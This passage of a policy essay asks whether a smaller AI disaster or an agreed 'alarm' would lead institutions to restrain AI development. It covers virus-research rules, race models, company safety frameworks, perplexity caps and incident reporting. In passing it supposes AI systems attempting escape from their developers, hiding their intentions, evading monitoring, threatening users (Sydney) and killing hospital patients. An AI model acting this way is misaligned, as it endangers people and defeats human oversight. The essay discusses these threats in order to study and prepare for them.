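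The explanation behind the prediction has held up less well. Many researchers at Anthropic now work in conditions similar to those in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Their colleagues share their fears and their chief executive agrees in public, yet most of them are still building more capable models. Some may still fear that demanding a halt would make them look extreme. Coxon gave a simpler reason, that they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build these models first. If he is right, they would have the same reason to continue even if an alarm removed all the embarrassment of calling for a halt.

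## Would a smaller AI disaster change what institutions do?

No event so far has led to agreement on what to do about AI, but a worse one might. Many people expect AI to do limited harm before it does catastrophic harm, and they hope the limited harm will prompt governments and companies to act. Yudkowsky thinks institutions would fail to make use of the warning. The closest real test is how governments treated risky virus research after covid-19. They did very little for years, and then the United States did quite a lot.

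### Why people hope for a warning shot

Safety rules often follow accidents. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. Within a year Congress passed an act that made companies show a new drug was safe before they sold it.

AI could plausibly provide a similar occasion. Companies replace their models often, so a misaligned model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt to escape instead of waiting until it could succeed. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one might break into a data centre expertly and then fail because it misjudged how people would respond.

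A visible failure would also make strict rules easier to justify, since governments find it hard to defend them when the danger exists only in forecasts. Amodei has written that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger may justify much stronger action on AI.

### The law of continued failure

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues against this kind of hope with what he calls the law of continued failure. His example is the United States, which uses a nine-digit Social Security number, stored as plain text, as the password for everyone's bank accounts and credit applications. A month before the essay, the credit bureau Equifax had announced that hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 140 million people. Yudkowsky argues that a country able to respond well to such a theft could have avoided using such a password in the first place.

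The rule applies only to massive and obvious failures. Yudkowsky accepts that an institution that does most things right but goes wrong at one or two steps may correct itself when prompted. He thought the treatment of AI risk was nowhere near that good. If people couldn't see why a danger thirty years away deserved some preparation, he didn't expect them to reason well after an ambiguous sign that it was only five years away.

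Later events mostly support him. In 2018 Congress let people freeze their credit files for free, which makes it harder for thieves to borrow in their names, but Americans still use Social Security numbers to prove who they are.

The 1937 poisoning is a counterexample. Letting companies sell untested medicines was at least as bad a failure as relying on a nine-digit password, yet a single disaster led to a much better law. Officials already knew what was wrong and had been trying since 1933 to get a stronger drug bill through Congress, but they didn't have the votes until people died.

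An institution can fail badly for years even though some of its people are competent. Yudkowsky's rule is most convincing when nobody in charge understands the problem, and weaker when those who understand it are narrowly losing an argument, because an accident can then change who wins.

### Virus research as a practice run

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and colleague at MIRI, applied the same reasoning to covid-19 in 2022. The year before, he had advised people in effective altruism to do all they could to improve governments' handling of biological risks, as practice for AI. He was especially concerned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. They do this to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to develop vaccines.

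Soares thought this virus research should be easy to stop. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The experiments had only a handful of enthusiastic supporters and often relied on public money that governments could withdraw. Yet he found that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could be catastrophic is more abstract. If governments didn't stop a few unprofitable experiments after a pandemic, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI after a warning shot.

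Nobody has established where the covid-19 virus came from, which weakens the comparison. If it spread from animals, the pandemic showed how much harm a new virus can do but gave no direct evidence that laboratories are dangerous. An AI disaster with a known cause would be a clearer warning about AI than covid-19 was about virus research.

Others replied that one case can't show how governments respond to warnings in general. Governments can do very badly at one task and still do well at another that looks harder. They have kept the number of nuclear powers small even though many countries had reasons to want the bomb, and they have destroyed most of the world's declared chemical weapons.

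These successes offer only limited encouragement for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and could pressure them. Chemical weapons had turned out to be of little use against a well-equipped army. Governments seem to find it fairly easy to ban things that nobody powerful wants very much, but many powerful people want AGI.

Some replies pointed out that far more people in effective altruism work on AI policy than on banning gain-of-function research, so the failure of a small campaign may be weak evidence of how a larger one would do. Governments also already know how to carry out some useful AI policies, such as export controls on chips. A warning shot might even work without governments, if it convinced researchers and company directors that misalignment was real and they put more effort into solving it.

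Soares had more sympathy for the idea that people with good advice would become more senior over time. But he thought anyone relying on this should explain why those people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

### What the United States did next

Soares's description was accurate in 2022 but no longer fits the United States. In May 2024 the Biden administration tightened its oversight of risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the pandemic and concerns about American-funded work in Wuhan had spurred the new rules. The rules required special reviews for more studies but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

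A year later President Trump went much further with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also called for suspending federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Within two days the National Institutes of Health had stopped accepting new applications to fund such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

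The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of several ways, such as helping it spread or resist vaccines, if the results could seriously harm society. Scientists whose work might fall under the ban need a review by an independent body before they can get federal money. Trump gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took 441. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension stays in place until they have issued it and set up the reviews.

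Scientists disagree about whether the policy is any good, so a strong response to a warning may still be the wrong one. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes microbiologists who fear the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

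Still, the government did change course after failing for years, which we shouldn't expect under the law of continued failure. But it was very slow, as Trump signed his order more than five years after the World Health Organization declared the covid-19 emergency. In *Caring, the problem within*, Simon Wain-Hobson traces the dispute back to 2011, when a laboratory made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes research of this kind, says movement came from "a most unexpected quarter" and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed.

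The United States hasn't dealt with the parts of the problem that most resemble AI. Officials could stop federally funded experiments quickly because they controlled the money. They need a new law to stop privately funded ones, and in July 2026 they were still leaving that question to a working group. Private companies pay for most of the leading AI research. The policy also lets scientists design dangerous pathogens on a computer, possibly with AI, unless they work with countries or organisations on a list of concern.

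### Sydney and the meaning of a near miss

Covid-19 was clearly a disaster, but many people who say they are waiting for a warning shot have something milder in mind, such as an AI that tries to deceive people and fails. The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that such an event won't settle anything, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

His example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released with its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney threatened to report some of its users to the police or even kill them. It couldn't do either, so people found it funny and turned its threats into songs and memes. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug and patched it. People who already feared that AI might become hostile could see Sydney as an early sign, but everyone else could see it as a silly chatbot that engineers had fixed.

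Gwern thinks this will keep happening. An AI that is too weak to do damage will also tend to look incompetent, and its attempts at manipulation may be laughably obvious. So people who say they will worry after a warning shot haven't said what would worry them.

A near miss can be read in two ways, because a disaster almost happened but didn't. Gwern gives the example of the Cold War, when officers several times came close to launching nuclear weapons by mistake. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, and others that the safeguards worked. Investigators of industrial accidents often find many earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance.

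Gwern concludes that there will be no warning shots, which goes too far. Deciding that an event revealed a danger always takes judgement, but people sometimes agree. Airlines and regulators, for example, collect reports of near misses and change their procedures in response. They can do this because they have agreed on what counts as a near miss and somebody has the job of investigating it. Gwern also uses "warning shot" only for events in which nothing bad happens, so his argument applies less well to an AI accident that kills people.

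### Groundwork before the event

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2025 that even a deadly accident might teach people nothing. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills thousands of patients because it decides they would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. The family of one victim suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some debate whether hospitals should have kept those patients alive.

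Elmore thinks a warning shot works on a person under three conditions.

- It gives them information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- They can recognise this information quickly.
- It points to something they should do next.

She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She knew enough linguistics to think that human-level conversation would be very hard for a machine to learn, so when she saw a computer talk, she immediately concluded that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime. Within months, she left her job in another field and started PauseAI US. Most people who tried ChatGPT had the same experience but didn't draw the same conclusion, and she attributes the difference to the ideas she already had.

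She thinks campaigners will benefit from a disaster roughly in proportion to how much they have prepared people for it. This is probably too simple, since luck and timing also matter, but Birkland's research on earthquakes and hurricanes supports the general idea. So does the drug law of 1938, which had a draft and supporters before the poisoning.

If Elmore's first condition is right and a warning shot works only on people who already know what it would mean, it will mostly mobilise those who are close to being convinced. That could still matter a great deal, because many people agree that AI is dangerous but give it little thought.

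### Which disasters might work

MIRI's 2026 analysis of warning shots gives a longer list of conditions. The event has to be likely to happen, and early enough for people to respond. It should be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and oppose further AI development in response. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready.

Preparing people for an event, as Elmore advises, is compatible with the event being unexpected. Elmore was ready for ChatGPT because she had a firm view about what a talking computer would mean, and it shocked her because she didn't expect to see one so soon. People need to know in advance what an event would show, without having got used to the idea that it will happen.

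MIRI graded several kinds of disaster on these conditions as pass, uncertain or fail, without giving numerical probabilities. It found serious weaknesses in every kind.

| Possible event | Why it might not lead people to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| A pandemic that somebody caused with AI's help | Investigators might never trace it to AI, and people might want more AI to fight the next one |
| AI directing military operations | Much of it is secret, it has spread gradually, and armed forces like the results |
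| Armed robots policing civilians | People have got used to each step so far, and might blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Drone software that easily beats older systems | Governments might see a reason to invest more |
| An AI cyberattack on essential services | People already expect cyberattacks, and might respond by buying AI for defence |

A shock to daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shut its pipeline because of a ransomware attack on its billing systems. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the hackers had never touched the pipeline's controls.

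MIRI's analysis concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Its standard is high because it calls for an immediate halt to work on more capable AI and counts a purely defensive response as a failure. Someone who thinks better testing or stronger cybersecurity would prevent a catastrophe could find the same table more hopeful.

A long list of conditions can also make success look less likely than it is. If a disaster has a 70% chance of meeting each of seven conditions, independently of the others, it has only an 8% chance of meeting them all. But with ten such disasters, the chance that at least one meets them all is about 58%. These numbers are invented, and the true figure for ten would be lower because repeated disasters would surprise people less each time. Even so, it matters whether people get one warning about AI or many.

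### Why a race might continue anyway

Even if a disaster convinced everyone that AI could be catastrophic, the companies or countries building it might carry on because each fears that a rival will get there first. David Tan (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Two players are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the slower player gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and both players suffer a loss D. Their average payoffs are:

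- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The advantage of going first is (1 − 2S)πV − I, which does not depend on the size of the disaster.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, and the player who comes second gets nothing.

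| | Deploys first | Comes second |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is safe (80%) | 90 | 0 |
| AGI is unsafe (20%) | −1,010 | −1,000 |
| Average | −130 | −200 |

Both players would do better if nobody deployed, since each would get 0. But deploying first is better than coming second, by 70, so each player races. Now suppose a warning shot convinces them that a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000. The average payoff becomes −1,930 for going first and −2,000 for coming second, so going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This range grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

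A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a company puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Going first then also reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 100 when the loss is 1,000, so the company's advantage from going first rises from 70 to 170. If a warning shot raises the loss to 10,000, the advantage rises to 1,070. Coxon gave a similar reason for why worried researchers stay at Anthropic.

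The effect of an accident depends heavily on whose AI causes it. If a company's own model fails, it may decide that its rival has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, against 70% for itself. With a loss of 1,000 in a disaster, the company then does better by 40 if it lets the rival go first. An accident at the rival would instead encourage the company to hurry.

### The assumptions behind the race

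Tan treats a warning shot mainly as news that a disaster would be worse than people thought. A real one would probably also make a disaster seem more likely, and that probability doesn't cancel out when players compare going first with coming second. With a prize of 100, if both players lower their estimate of safety from 80% to 40%, the advantage of going first falls from 70 to 30. They still race, and would prefer to come second only if their estimate fell below 10%. At the 40% estimate, they would stop racing if the prize were worth less than 25.

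The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan makes it because he is modelling a race that has already begun. If the rival might wait too, the size of the disaster matters again. In the first example, a player who waits gets 0 if the rival also waits and −200 if it doesn't, compared with −130 for deploying. Waiting is better if the chance that the rival will wait is above 35%. If the loss rises to 10,000, that chance only has to be above 3.5%.

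A warning shot could therefore make restraint much easier between players who trust each other even a little. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model from RAND, an American research organisation, in which two countries choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the expected harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. The two models differ mainly in whether a player can still influence what its rival does. Inspections could help by showing each side that the other was holding back, but Tan warns that they could also set off a final sprint if they revealed that one side was about to finish.

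The prize also has to go almost entirely to the winner. If the runner-up received 45% of it, the advantage of going first would disappear in the example. Leading AI companies have stayed fairly close to one another so far, and more than one of them makes money, so a race between companies may be less extreme than the one Tan describes. Tan imagines an AGI that would let one country dominate all the others, which would make coming second much worse.

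Finally, the loss has to fall equally on everyone. A company that caused an accident might face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation that its rivals escaped, and losses that only the deployer bears don't cancel out. Tan's proposals rely on this. He would make companies put up money they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification, or make the winner share the prize. He accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to get governments to adopt such measures. His model shows what a government would have to change after a disaster, but not whether it would do so.

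### How much time a warning leaves

A warning shot is useful only if it leaves enough time to act before AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that for 24 months AI can cause a serious accident but not a catastrophe, and that a government needs 18 months to pass and enforce new rules. The accident would have to happen in the first six months. If AI progressed twice as fast, this period would last 12 months, and even an accident on the first day would come too late. If it progressed half as fast, the period would last 48 months, and an accident in the first 30 would leave enough time.

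So slower progress helps by allowing more accidents to happen before a catastrophe and by giving people longer to respond to each one. But people can get used to a series of small accidents, as they did with Sydney. A sudden jump in ability would be more shocking, but it might not cause a survivable accident before the catastrophe. A capable AI that was hiding its intentions might also avoid any attempt it expected to fail, so that the only warnings came from weaker or more reckless systems.

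American officials took more than 14 months to turn Trump's order on virus research into a policy. METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixteenfold in 14 months. The officials could, however, stop new grant applications in two days, because they already had the authority and knew which money to withhold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends that governments build the same kind of capacity for AI, so that they can halt dangerous work as soon as they have the political will.

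When AI agents escaped in 2026, the warning had a clear cause and came early enough to act on, but the people it alarmed had not agreed in advance on a response.

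## Can an alarm for AI be built in advance?

To make fire alarms work, people had to design a detector that turns a little smoke into a loud noise and make a rule that everyone goes outside when they hear it. Grace thinks AI has no such alarm because people haven't built one. So even if Yudkowsky is right that no advance in AI will settle the argument by itself, people could agree beforehand on how to respond to a particular advance. Companies and governments have been trying to do this since 2023, and they have done better at producing evidence than at binding anyone to act on it.

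### A rule written in calm

To build an alarm, Grace proposes choosing measurable signs whose importance doesn't depend much on anyone's judgement, and choosing them before people have social reasons to interpret them one way or the other. People with authority should endorse both the signs and the precaution to take when each one appears. Somebody then has to measure carefully how far away each sign is and publicise the results.

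Suppose governments agreed today that once AI could complete month-long software tasks half the time, no company would train a more capable model until outside testers had approved its safeguards. METR's latest figure for this task length is 27 hours, and a working month is 167 hours, so METR could announce that the threshold was between two and three doublings away. People could still disagree about what the figure meant, but they would all know that at 167 hours, training more capable models would require outside approval.

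Grace adds that the measure needn't be accurate. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm goes off, for example, even if burnt toast triggered it. This standard seems too lax, since Proulx and Richardson think false alarms make occupants respond less to later alarms. An AI alarm that stopped a profitable project unnecessarily would probably lose support even faster.

If a company decides in advance when to halt a training run, nobody has to look afraid later, as with a dormitory's fire rules. A director who wants to halt a run would normally have to tell her colleagues that she finds their work frightening. If the company wrote a rule two years ago, she can point to it, and anyone who wants to continue has to explain why it no longer applies.

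But a company can change a rule it wrote for itself, which students in a dormitory can't do. It has the most reason to change the rule when obeying it would be expensive, whereas going outside takes students ten minutes.

### From test to consequence

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that follow much of Grace's recipe. Each company defines capability thresholds, or levels of ability, in advance and promises stated safeguards for models above them. Evaluations measure what a model can do, and a designated person or committee decides whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels of risk, and Google DeepMind has critical capability levels. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with clear triggers and named decision bodies, but finds that each company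 has planned mostly for itself.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 for other developers to adopt.

1. Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from the performance of smaller ones.
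2. Before releasing it, the developer runs tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory research.
3. If the results approach a "yellow line", the developer adds protections and oversight before going further.
4. If the model crosses the "red line" of "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.
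5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model.

The weak point is between the second step and the fourth. A test produces a score, while the red line concerns what people could do with the model's help. Somebody has to judge which score means that an amateur could now get hold of a pathogen, and in a voluntary framework that person usually works for the developer.

Anthropic ran into this problem in May 2025. It couldn't establish that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, including filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. So an ambiguous test result can still lead to precautions if the developer treats doubt as a reason to act. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that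 internal standards have some influence on companies' decisions. In both cases the precaution cost the company far less than a long pause would have.

### Lines that nobody can see

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A model can therefore set off an alarm at one company when a similar model at a rival does not.

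Uncertainty about where danger begins can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate negotiations, in which people pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. They cooperate much less when they don't know how much the fund needs.

Suppose a disaster will cost each of ten players 20 unless their fund reaches 100, and nine of them have paid in a total of 90. If the tenth player knows the target, she can pay 10 and save 20. Now suppose the target could be anything from 50 to 150, with equal probability. Her 10 would only cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 50%, which is worth 2 to her, so she keeps her money. If all ten players reason this way, nobody pays and each loses 20. If each paid 15 instead, the fund would reach 150 and prevent the disaster whatever the target.

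A company deciding whether to pause is in much the same position, since each extra month of caution costs it a definite amount and makes everyone a little safer. An agreed line could help even if it were somewhat arbitrary, as long as crossing it brought a definite penalty. A speed limit works this way, even though driving does not become dangerous at exactly 70 miles an hour.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

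The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, came closest to a real alarm. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the necessary safety procedures in place, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

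On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. The company had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it hadn't. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (AI Productivity, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*).

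The new policy has a public roadmap of safety goals and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), and outsiders will review some of the company's work. Anthropic now has discretion over whether to continue development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026).

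Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. They asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic's reasoning is hard to fault, since in a race like the one Tan modelled, a company that stops alone loses the prize and prevents little of the danger. But Anthropic could have seen this in 2023, when it already had rivals. A commitment is useful because it holds even when whoever made it wants to be released, and Anthropic gave this one up because of competitive pressure, which was always the most likely reason it would want to. It might have done better to promise to pause only if its main rivals paused too. That promise would have committed the company to less, but the company would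 have had less reason to abandon it.

### A shared yardstick

In September 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Two months later, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a measure on which developers could base such slowdowns.

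Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with 1 being a perfect score and higher numbers being worse. Before each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next word, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its average loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, which is the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

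OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, tested on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity itself rose from about 2% to about 14%.

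Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

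Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but saw three problems with using this one as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

- **It misses later training.** Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned from a huge body of text but before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.
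- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able, at almost no cost.
- **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this kind of training carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

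He would also track the abilities of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that never expected the letter Z would give some real words a probability of zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

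They also worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods. Once the limit rose, or somebody broke it, AI could improve very suddenly. They still favour the proposal, because they think AI development should slow down now for several reasons and any real standard could improve with time. But nobody can say which level of perplexity is dangerous, and someone who isn't yet convinced would want to know. Pachocki himself concedes that the measure is detached from tests that people could use to decide what to do.

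Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much such a limit could achieve. Among models that anyone can download, capability scores at equal perplexity rose about half as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as scores at the frontier of those models. If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap. They might not, since companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

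The two companies have at least begun to publish how fast they are moving. They rarely did this before, and it gives information to competitors. They now have the measurement in Grace's recipe, but they have not agreed on the line or on who would enforce it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't name an adjudicator.

### Watching from inside

Grace suggests that AI companies could have something like fire wardens, who would follow the evidence about safety and could order a project to stop. Companies have now let in outside evaluators to follow that evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR and three other organisations.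 They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can make it much harder for a company to keep a dangerous result secret. Fire wardens can also tell people to leave, and Proulx and Richardson's work suggests that this is what gets people moving. The agreements let the assessors publish, but the company still decides whether to stop.

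### What the law counts as an incident

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The code also asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models might pass it. This resembles Grace's idea of publicising the distance, but the estimate is meant mainly for the authorities.

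Such duties could shorten delays like the one in Australia, where the government learned in September of a breach that had happened in June. But they cover only what the law counts as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented cases.

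Assessors apply the criteria in order, first asking whether AI contributed to the incident and whether the subject is excluded, as military uses may be. Some events then count as urgent before anyone is hurt, such as an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. For other events, assessors consider whether similar incidents form a pattern, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. They also look at near misses.

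| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate to international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; data poisoning involving several AI agents |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a failure to pass on a credible warning |

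The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause and were harder to apply to harm that builds up gradually. The Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Judging each image separately would have missed the scale of the problem, while grouping the images led to escalation. Even so, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category when the team used the scale's numerical descriptions. It is therefore unclear how much of the result came from the rules and how much from the judgement of the people applying them.

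The results are least reassuring for the dangers that the fire-alarm argument is about. The case of the misaligned agent triggered only an alert, and the alleged ricin plot triggered nothing. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the ten cases and scored them, so the test can reveal gaps but can't establish how often the criteria would work.

A more basic problem is that current laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, becomes a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief already has the model. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report any case of smallpox immediately. An alarm for AI would need more rules like this, which require reports early enough for people to respond.

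For ongoing harms, the paper recommends the approach banks take to fraud, which is to expect some losses and raise the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm that rang whenever this number was above zero would never stop, but a sudden doubling would be worth investigating.

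### Planning the response

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and set out what providers should do before, during and after an emergency. Zhang and colleagues think China's rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, along with published thresholds. They compare these requirements to building codes for fire resistance, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which help once a fire has started.

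China has an advantage because its emergency system already establishes who gives orders once an emergency begins and can mobilise resources quickly. But the system doesn't ensure that officials would recognise an emergency in a laboratory, or that they would want to slow a leading Chinese company before anything had gone wrong.

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those assessed as less likely than one in 100,000 years, according to Mengesha and colleagues. At METR's latest rate, the tasks that AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer in two years. Planning for the most likely danger can also fail. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

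The alternative is to ask what capabilities a government would need in many different emergencies. If a model copied itself to rented computers tonight, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need legal power to make the cloud provider shut the machines down. Officials can check whether these capabilities exist even if they disagree about how likely such an escape is.

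In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against a range of scenarios. Bringing institutions together quickly and acting jointly with other countries came out as useful under almost every strategy a government might adopt. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The team rated each capability at most twice and treats the rankings as illustrative. But if further work supports them, people who disagree about the danger could agree on much of the preparation.

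### The missing authority

The present arrangements for AI divide four functions of a fire alarm (evidence, authority, commitment and common knowledge) among different bodies.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Authority | Commitment | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company's own tests | The company | It can revise its promises | Public policies with differing thresholds |
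| Shared perplexity limits | One number, open to gaming | None named | Only proposed | Possible, if companies test on the same text |
| Embedded assessors | Detailed, partly redacted | They can publish | Agreements on access | Only of what they publish |
| Incident-reporting laws | Mostly after harm | The state can demand reports | A legal duty to report | Limited, as reports go to officials |
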